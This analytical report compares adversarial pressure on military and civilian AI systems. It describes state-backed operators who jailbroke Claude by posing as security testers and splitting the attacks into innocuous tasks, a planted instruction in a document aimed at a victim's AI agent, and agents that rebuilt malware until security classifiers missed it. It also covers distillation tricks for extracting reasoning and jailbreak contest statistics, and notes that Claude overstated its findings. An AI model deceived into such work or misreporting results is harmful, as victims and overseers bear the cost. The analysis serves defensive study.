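What attackers know about the model differs less clearly between military and civilian systems, because access varies so much within each setting. Someone who downloads an open-weight model knows more about it than Ukraine is publicly known to have learned about any Russian drone. But investigators who read a Molniya's list of targets knew more about that drone than a spammer knows about Gmail's filter. On the public evidence, civilian attackers have the fullest access to models, and they get it sooner and more easily. Capture therefore makes at most a difference of degree, and it does not support the claim that military systems face more pressure.

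Military and civilian systems can also use the same underlying model. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an expert at the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington said in May 2025 that Ukraine's AI capabilities came from the commercial sector, open source and other available technology. If a drone maker starts with a public image-recognition model and trains it further on pictures of tanks, the enemy can download the original without capturing a drone. They would still have to guess which version the maker chose and what the further training changed.

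## State-backed attackers against civilian systems

An army can learn about a drone's software by stealing it, without having to recover a crashed drone. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, describes a hacking group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It also scanned email services and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

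State-backed attackers target banks, company networks, AI laboratories and chatbots as well as military systems, sometimes with the same staff. An FBI alert of August 2026 concerns a China-linked group that targets both the military and critical infrastructure. This overlap is the basis of an argument against the claim that war is different. Lohn contrasted film recommenders with national security systems, whose adversaries are well resourced and highly motivated. But if the strongest attackers work in both settings, their skill and money cannot be what distinguishes military systems from civilian ones.

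### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its product for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

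A person began each attack by naming a target. The group's software then divided the work into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to copies of Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a network, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

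Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of requests, but doesn't show the calculation. Most of the tools were free programs that security testers also use. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The whole account comes from Anthropic, which names no victims and publishes no technical evidence.

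The campaign put adversarial pressure on an AI system at one point, when the state-backed attackers jailbroke a model by deceiving it into work that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. After that, they relied on software flaws and stolen passwords, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that the attackers tried to fool any AI the victims were using. Most of the campaign therefore targeted computer networks rather than AI models.

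### Four months inside Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) had already blamed TraderTraitor for the previous record theft, of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit.

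Binance has published a preliminary account of how the thieves got in. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already identified the engineer's role and teammates. Over the following months, the team traced 57 threats to North Korea, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. In September, a fake recruiter gave a second engineer two job interviews and an "assignment" containing malware, which the security software on the engineer's laptop did not detect.

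On 20 October the attackers used that laptop and an internal AI tool to reach the devices of two more engineers. Nine days later they got into the service that approves transfers and moved 233 million units of one currency in four minutes, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about 2.85 billion dollars, leaving the attackers with roughly 3.5 billion.

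Not everyone accepts the attribution. President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, dismissed the accusation as absurd, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). But two private firms that trace cryptocurrency named the same group within a day of the theft, before the FBI did.

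TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026), by one of those firms, puts North Korea's thefts in 2026 at 7.4 billion dollars. About 85 percent of that came from one attack, on Binance, so the total mostly reflects how much money was at stake there. The 57 threats are a better measure of pressure. They are far fewer than the billions of messages that Gmail blocks, but attackers had tailored at least some of them to particular engineers.

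Binance's account also leaves unclear whether the attackers attacked the model inside the internal tool by deceiving it, or just used the tool's permissions as any logged-in employee could.

### Copying a chatbot by questioning it

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill someone else's, which is a form of extraction. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

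The September report describes much larger campaigns. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. They saved this reasoning and used it to train Alibaba's Qwen models. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved to another. Smaller campaigns by four other companies bring the total to about 190 million exchanges. This is 12 times the February figure, but the periods differ and Anthropic may also have become better at detecting such campaigns.

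Claude makes no error when it answers an ordinary question, even if the customer plans to copy the answer. The adversarial pressure comes from attempts to get past the defences, which include software that looks for copying and measures that hide Claude's full reasoning. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful tricks on a larger scale. Spammers use the same method when they test 20 versions of an advertisement.

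Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US export controls meant to slow them down. But Google also reports frequent attempts to copy its Gemini models and says it blocked more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing their reasoning, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*.

Anthropic's and Google's reports are poor evidence that states are attacking models. Anthropic blames companies rather than the Chinese government for the copying attempts, and Google attributed those it saw to private firms and researchers. Google also had not seen state-backed groups attack leading models directly. The copying attempts do show that private opponents can be rich, skilled and persistent.

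### What a government adds

A government can keep paying its hackers when an operation fails, whereas criminals have to live on what they steal, which favours quick attacks on easy victims. China has spent a decade training hackers and promoting hacking contests, according to Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. North Korea's hackers bring in money through thefts that help the country withstand sanctions and probably help pay for its weapons.

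Steady pay also lets attackers be patient. Binance stopped the first intrusion in June, and the attackers kept trying until they got in through a different engineer. GTG-1002 appears to have handed its access to other teams, which could keep spying after the original operators moved to new targets.

A state-backed attacker can find out a lot about its victims. The Russian group, for example, broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and combined guest records with data from the guests' devices to identify Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A government can also use intercepted calls and informants, though the public reports don't cover whether the Russian government did so here.

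Finally, a government can protect its hackers from arrest. The FBI asked companies to block 628 cryptocurrency addresses, which can stop some of the money but leaves the thieves free. Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that a group of 11 countries that monitors sanctions says the TraderTraitor unit began under North Korea's spy agency. If that is right, the thieves work for the authorities who could arrest them.

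### AI tools for ordinary criminals

Capable AI could give criminals some of these advantages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. If this length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from *H*₀ to

*H* = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months, or growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two newer models then beat that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure its limit. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network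 in six of ten attempts. Two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, AISI said, as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

But AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Binance's attackers took months to get that access. AISI also tested what a model can do for an authorized user, while criminals may have to use weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models.

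If Anthropic's September report is right, criminals have achieved a lot with the weaker models. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate later collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that it is no longer possible to tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state is behind it.

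These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, not typical ones, and other companies describe a smaller change. Google reported in February 2026 that state-backed groups used Gemini to research victims and write code but had not achieved a "paradigm shift", according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. By May, Google had found a previously unknown software flaw that somebody had probably exploited with AI's help and meant to use against many victims, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*. The security company ESET says in its report for April to September 2026 that state-backed groups mainly use AI to speed up laborious tasks, according to a summary by Bulgarian National Television.

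AI gives criminals labour and technical knowledge that they once had to hire. It can't protect them from arrest or give them an intelligence service's files, and states can use the same tools. Even so, AI weakens the argument that an army's opponents belong in a separate category because they are more skilled.

### Theft, spying and preparation

Most state attacks on civilian organisations are not attempts to make an AI model err, so they are better evidence about computer security than about AI. ESET found that China-linked groups mainly gathered intelligence, mostly from governments, while Russian groups attacked government, defence and military organisations, especially in Ukraine. Chinese groups also seek lasting access to essential services, which many experts think is preparation for disrupting those services in a war.

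Some states have gone beyond preparation. An April 2026 alert by US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* links to a report that an attack by Iranian hackers shut down a British power generator for four days. These attacks can do serious damage, but nothing in the reports suggests that the hackers had to fool an AI model.

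In some cases, however, the attacker does need an AI system to fail. The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until none did. Many of these products use trained models, so this is evasion by a state-backed attacker. CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that in October 2026 the Russian security company F6 found a document containing a hidden instruction for the victim's AI agent to gather certain types of file in one folder. A text file with information about those files then went to the attackers' server. F6 could not say which group was responsible, though it saw signs of a state-backed operation.

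Most of these attacks still differ from battlefield deception in their timing. A spy can test malware in private and send it when it is ready, and an evasion that works a day later is usually just as useful. The crew of a painted truck need the drone's model to fail in the few minutes when the drone is overhead. This short window makes their task harder, so it doesn't by itself mean more pressure on the model. But it gives an army a reason to save its best trick for an important day, as the Belfer Center report warns.

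States also concentrate their efforts. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and the Russian group more than 20, out of millions. In an invented example, a government assigns 1,000 hackers to attack 50,000 foreign companies and 100 engineers to work against ten enemy weapons. The companies together face ten times as much effort, but each weapon has ten engineers working against it, while there is only one hacker for every 50 companies. Such averages hide the variation within each group. Binance had a patient team working only against it, while many military systems, such as those for payroll, face no enemy trying to deceive them.

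A state at war can also use physical force. Bombing a radar station can leave the other side with only a camera, which paint or a decoy may fool, though the bombing itself isn't an attempt to make a model err. An army can use force to capture drones and study them. A hacker in Pyongyang can't destroy an exchange's backup system with a missile, but civilian systems can be physically attacked in wartime too.

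### One model for soldiers and shoppers

Anthropic discovered by accident that some commercial models already have military users. It reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person they were tracking was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the requests exposed working passwords to a government database.

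Nobody had attacked these customers, but they were relying on Claude without knowing it, so any weakness in Claude was also a weakness in their work. An attacker could open an ordinary account, test thousands of hidden instructions, and put one that works into a document that a military analyst or a shop's customer-service agent will ask the model to read. The document F6 found works on the same principle.

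The attack may fail if the army uses a different version of the model or gives it fewer tools. An army can also run its own copy on a closed network, where an outsider can't see the results. The attacker would then have to work from a similar model. In RAND's experiment with small images, that was enough to do most of the damage.

Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese groups seeking AI research and models had gone beyond AI companies to target organisations that use AI in government, the military, healthcare and the media, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If one model serves all of these sectors, an attempt to fool it counts as adversarial pressure on both military and civilian systems, whichever the attacker meant to target, so the two cannot be compared separately.

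State attacks on companies show that companies, as well as armies, face skilled and well-funded opponents. An enemy in war may still need a particular model to fail at a particular time more often, and may put more effort into attacking each of the few systems that matter to it.

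## Mass jailbreaking and targeted attacks

A government can assign ten engineers to defeat a single enemy weapon. By contrast, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a popular chatbot, and most people who try know little about models. The two kinds of pressure are hard to compare by counting attempts alone, because a prepared attempt is much more likely to succeed than a casual one.

### One chance in a thousand, a thousand times

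Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by ordinary users | 0.1 percent | 63 percent |
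| 1 by a skilled opponent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 by a skilled opponent | 30 percent | 83 percent |

The thousand users beat a single prepared attempt but lose to five. It takes about 357 casual attempts to match one prepared attempt.

The 63 percent is the chance that at least one user succeeds, which is what worries the developer. A user who tries ten times has only about a 1 percent chance, and the user who succeeds may only want something minor, such as a rude joke. An army makes all five attempts for the same purpose, so the 83 percent is its own chance of getting what it wants.

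### Copied attempts

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a thousand people paste the same jailbreak from a forum, it will work for nearly all of them or for nearly none. The chance of at least one success is then close to 0.1 percent, instead of the 63 percent for independent attempts. If they use 20 different methods, with 50 people copying each, the chance is about 2 percent. So the number of different methods matters more than the number of attempts.

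The same correction applies to the skilled opponent's figures. If the paint either fools that version of the detector or doesn't, then five trucks with identical stripes will either all get past or all be caught. The chance that at least one gets past is then 30 percent rather than 83 percent.

Once a method works, other attackers can copy it instead of starting with one chance in a thousand. Copying also helps the defender, since a fix for that method stops everyone who copied it. The formula ignores that attackers who learn from their failures raise *p* as they go, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

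### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from the leading AI companies. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it, and AISI and several developers sponsored it. The models acted as agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. They were placed in 44 simulated jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare. Participants tried to make the models break their rules and, for instance, reveal another patient's records.

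Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, some 900 each, and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in 3.4 percent of attempts. Every model failed repeatedly. The organisers also calculated success rates per session, which were 5.7 percent when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1 percent when they hid instructions in material the agent would read.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per task, the models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the tasks. With ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100 percent. At the contest's average success rate of 3.4 percent, ten independent attempts would have had only a 29 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

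Most of this difference comes from selection. The participants made 1.8 million attempts to find these attacks, and anyone who reuses them has a high chance of success without repeating that work. So mass attempts can give a small group ready-made attacks of the kind listed in the table for a skilled opponent. The attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones.

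But the contest is poor evidence of how much pressure chatbots face in daily use, because the attempts would not have happened without the $171,800 in prizes that the organisers offered. The results show how well the models withstood the attacks that the contest prompted.

### Thousands of hours for one jailbreak

In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws. AI developers mostly want reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests with little change. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two large tests of software that screens what users ask Claude and what it answers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break it. Anthropic offered up to 15,000 dollars, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

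Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for every hour the whole group worked.

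The demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. Anthropic left the defences unchanged all week, and participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer counted. Without that grader, someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out if they were right.

A later version did better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, which found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, so the measured *p* is about 0.0005 percent. At that rate, attackers would need roughly 137,000 independent attempts for an even chance of finding such a vulnerability. Participants in the 2025 contest made that many in a little over two days. But one success is too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

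FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, measured how much an attacker must spend to find a universal jailbreak. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the cost is about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so the cost for those two is above 14,200 dollars.

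FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had helped compose. On Grok, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the experts' attacks produced 385. On Gemini, the figures were 18 and 231. If each jailbreak corresponds to one of the attacks tried, expert guidance raised the success rate from about 6 to 77 percent on Grok and from about 2 to 46 percent on Gemini. Neither kind of attack worked on the two sturdier models. All the attacks used publicly documented techniques, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would fare against an opponent who invents a new one.

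### From ten minutes to seven hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute invent new jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological weapons. The earlier one took an expert 10 minutes to break, and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

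This is good evidence that some defences have improved, but it makes the improvement look faster than it was. On the earlier system, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new attack. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

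Safeguards are weaker for subjects other than biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of AISI's red team, reports that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. It also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The 2026 results don't show that jailbreaking keeps taking experts more effort. The red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI then found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. These tests covered a different subject from the seven-hour test. For GPT-5.6, the testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning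 and see how it classified each message, so an outsider would probably need longer.

Before the release, OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The best attack it found succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further fixes. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards for over a month.

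AISI's few experts still found jailbreaks. OpenAI worked to block the ones they reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Later that month, FAR.AI's search found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can hold because a system can withstand every known technique and still have weaknesses that a skilled team will find. A low success rate for the crowd is therefore a poor guide to the *p* of a prepared attempt.

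OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that it refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests on hacking, against 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI chose both the tests and the comparison, and the figures cover only the model's own refusals, which are one layer of the defence.

### Eight hundred findings about medical chatbots

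Much less is public about military red-teaming. In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of a test of language models meant to summarise doctors' notes and give medical advice as a chatbot in military medicine. According to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models. They reported over 800 findings, which Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) describes as potential vulnerabilities and biases.

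The 800 findings can't be compared with the contest's 62,000 because the published accounts don't separate biases, which appear without any attacker, from weaknesses that an attacker could use. The accounts also omit the number of attempts participants made, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

The exercise closely resembles a civilian one. Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the military exercise, also ran a public test for NIST in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. The Pentagon's programme also aims to develop crowdsourced ways of checking AI, according to MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*. The military borrowed the civilian method of using many testers for these medical chatbots, on a small scale.

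Enemy engineers have more reason to attack models that find targets, and public results on those models are scarcer still. RAND's tests on a Jeep covered a few detectors and didn't measure how much expert effort an attack takes. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to test battlefield systems properly but has published no results. There seem to be no public military figures comparable to the 10 minutes and seven hours that AISI measured. Armies may well have such figures and keep them secret, so the shortage of public results doesn't show that they do little testing.

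### Weaknesses held in reserve

People who jailbreak chatbots often have good reasons to report how they did it. Some enter contests that pay only for submitted attacks, and others want the credit. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* aims, among other things, to provide a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. A developer who learns of a weakness from such a report can fix it before someone more dangerous uses it.

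An army that discovers how to blind an enemy's detector has every reason to stay quiet. The Belfer Center report warned that it might save the method for a critical moment. Whether this is wise depends on the chance *s* that the weakness still exists when that moment comes. If using the method exposes it, waiting pays when

*s* · *L* > *N*

where *L* is the gain from using it later and *N* the gain from using it now. Suppose the method would save one truck today or 20 on the first day of an offensive a year away. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the enemy closes the weakness by accident, perhaps through routine retraining, the chance that it survives the year is 0.9^12, or 28 percent. Waiting then saves 5.6 trucks on average, so the army should wait.

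If there is a 30 percent chance each month that an update removes the weakness, it has only a 1.4 percent chance of lasting the year, and waiting saves less than a third of a truck on average. Russia's drones may be updated that often, since they can change every two or three months. Frequent updates therefore protect a model even when its owner doesn't know about the weakness.

Another drawback of waiting is that an army can't be sure its method works unless it has a functioning captured drone to test it on, and a trial in the field may reveal the method to the enemy.

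Civilian attackers can keep weaknesses secret too. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2026 for a universal jailbreak on questions about biology, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A criminal or a spy who expects to gain more than a bounty from a jailbreak will keep it secret. GTG-1002 had no reason to tell Anthropic how it had deceived Claude. Whether attackers keep a weakness secret depends on what they want, and secrecy is likely to be more common in war only because more of the attackers need surprise.

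A defender can't distinguish an enemy who has found no weakness from one who has found a weakness and is waiting to use it. When thousands of people are trying to break a chatbot, a month without failures is evidence that it is hard to break, provided its owner can recognise a failure. A month without failures is very weak evidence that a military system is secure if the enemy may be saving its best attack for an offensive.

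### Are civilian models better tested?

One argument is that chatbots can be tested against attack more thoroughly than military systems can. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 6 percent after 50 failed attempts and 0.003 percent after 100,000. A chatbot's developer can get 100,000 attempts from a week-long public test, but no army can stage that many realistic deceptions with real trucks.

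A new model can also benefit from attacks on its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company tested the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A military detector, by contrast, might not face a determined opponent until its owner most needs it to work.

The statistics are only reliable if future attempts resemble past ones. An expert could still succeed after amateurs have failed a hundred thousand times, and AISI has broken every system it tested, including those that the public had attacked for years. This evidence suggests that years of mass attack have made leading chatbots resistant to known methods and harder to break, but not secure.

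Public exposure also doesn't strengthen a model by itself. FAR.AI found its hundredfold gap between products that were all open to the public. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them, and found almost no relation to how capable the model is. Public attacks don't help a company that ignores the flaws they reveal. An army could end up with a sturdier model without any public exposure if it hires a good red team and acts on its findings.

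The two groups of models also fail in different ways, so developers can't learn how to recognise a plywood decoy howitzer from millions of jailbreak attempts. The most relevant civilian experience for a military detector would come from other image-recognition systems with real opponents, such as content filters and the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.

Armies that adopt commercial language models can get some of the benefit of mass jailbreaking, because the models have already been trained to resist jailbreaks. But an army that runs its own copy on a closed network may not get the company's monitoring software, and further training on military documents could weaken the model's refusals. The army would then be using a version that hardly anyone has attacked, even though the civilian version has survived many attacks.

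The leading chatbots are probably better tested than most military models against large numbers of ordinary attackers, and their developers know more about how they fail. Public evidence doesn't clearly show that civilian models would better resist a small expert team with time to prepare. AISI took hours to break systems that had withstood thousands of hours of other people's attempts, and nobody has published a comparable attempt on a military system.

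## How much of the input an opponent shapes

Every attempt in the 2025 jailbreaking contest came from someone trying to break a model. In daily use, most people ask a chatbot for help with a letter or a recipe, so attackers write only a small share of its input. Opponents may shape more of the input to a battlefield drone, because the enemy owns many of the vehicles below it. If opponents shape most of a military system's input but little of a civilian system's, the two settings might differ in kind, not just in degree.

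Whether they do depends on the denominator, which is the total that the opponents' inputs are a share of.

### One payment in a thousand

Suppose a bank's model checks 100,000 payments, and thieves are behind 100 of them. The model flags 60 of the thieves' payments and, by mistake, 100 honest ones. The opponents' share is then

- 0.1 percent of all inputs (100 of 100,000),
- 100 percent of the inputs of the class sought, which here means fraudulent payments (100 of 100),
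- 38 percent of the inputs flagged (60 of 160).

The proposal seems convincing mainly because it is easy to count all payments as the bank's input but only enemy tanks as the army's. A drone that searches a road for military trucks mostly films asphalt, trees and houses, and the enemy may shape only a few percent of that footage. If we count only what each system is looking for, the military trucks do all belong to the enemy, but the fraudulent payments also all come from thieves.

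If we count only the things a system is built to find, the share that opponents shape can't distinguish military systems from civilian ones. That share is 100 percent by definition for any system that looks for things opponents own or make, and zero for a system that looks for tumours in X-rays or worn bearings in a helicopter.

Opponents also shape inputs to different degrees. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) warns that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into sending the money themselves. The customer, the phone and the security code can then all be genuine, and the fraudster may have chosen only the recipient and the amount.

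In content moderation, the measured share of forbidden content also depends on whether a platform counts uploads or views. The copies of the Christchurch video that Facebook blocked during upload were inputs to its filters, but a count of views would not include them. A platform with a good filter can therefore report a tiny share of forbidden content among views even when the share among uploads is much larger.

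### Counting spam, fraud and bots

Spam made up 44.99 percent of all email sent worldwide in 2025, according to *Spam and phishing in 2025* by the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky can't know the figure to two decimal places, because it has to estimate the world's mail from the part it sees.

According to the EBA, fraud made up around 0.002 percent of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or one euro in 50,000. It still came to 4.2 billion euros, up from 3.5 billion in 2023. Fraud's share of the number of payments could be quite different, because one large transfer between companies is worth as much as thousands of card purchases.

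Programs produced over 53 percent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 percent a year earlier, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Much of this traffic comes from legitimate programs, such as those that index pages for search engines. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* cites the same research for the malicious share, 40 percent of all traffic, and adds that malicious and legitimate programs are hard to tell apart. The 40 percent figure therefore depends on how Imperva, which sells protection against bots, classified the doubtful cases.

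### How many of Russia's drones are decoys

Russia attacks Ukraine with large groups of long-range drones, some of which are decoys. The Shahed carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms. The Gerbera decoy is the same size as the Shahed and looks similar on radar, but weighs about a tenth as much. The Parodiya is a smaller plywood decoy with a metal-coated ball inside that makes it appear larger on radar.

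Press accounts in 2025 put the decoys at about half of the total. Soha, a Vietnamese news site, attributed this figure to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. But early in 2025, the institute's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of launches were Shaheds, and called the number "extremely uncertain". Kyiv Post carried an assessment that decoys made up as many as 50 to 60 percent of launches from September to November 2024.

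Better figures became available in September 2025, when official sources began publishing the approximate number of strike drones in each attack. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 12,728 strike drones among 21,519 launches from September to December, which leaves 41 percent as decoys. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* quotes Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, giving much the same split, but he probably relied on the same records.

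Anokhin's total for all of 2025 also gives 41 percent. But each of his estimates for January to August is 59 percent of that month's launches, so the total adds no evidence about the share of decoys in those months, which could have been higher early in the year.

The share of decoys seems to have fallen a little further in the first half of 2026. *Prolonged Russian air strikes against Ukraine* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites an air-force count of 2,200 drones between 31 March and 8 April, of which 1,430 were Shahed-type. The other 35 percent were presumably mostly decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also gives 35 percent for the 6,583 drones launched in April. An analyst quoted in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) estimated 30 to 40 percent for May.

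Russia's production plans suggest a higher share of decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, so decoys would make up 45 percent of the total. Plans are weaker evidence than launches, and Frontliner estimates that decoys make up 35 to 40 percent of large raids.

By October 2026 outsiders could no longer work out the share of decoys from the air force's reports. In UNN's *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russian jet-powered drones* (2026), Ihnat explains that the reports now list ordinary Shaheds together with Gerberas and Parodiyas, and jet-powered drones separately. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 Russian drones in November, 2,809 of them jet-powered. If every jet-powered drone was armed, decoys were at most 56 percent of the total, and Owl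 Insight thinks the real number was low.

Figures for shorter periods support that view. In the week of 22 to 28 November, 1,126 of just over 1,900 drones were jet-powered, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, so decoys made up at most about 41 percent. On some days the jet-powered share reached 95 percent, according to Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026), so decoys made up at most about 5 percent. The 2025 average may already be a poor guide to what Ukrainian radar crews see.

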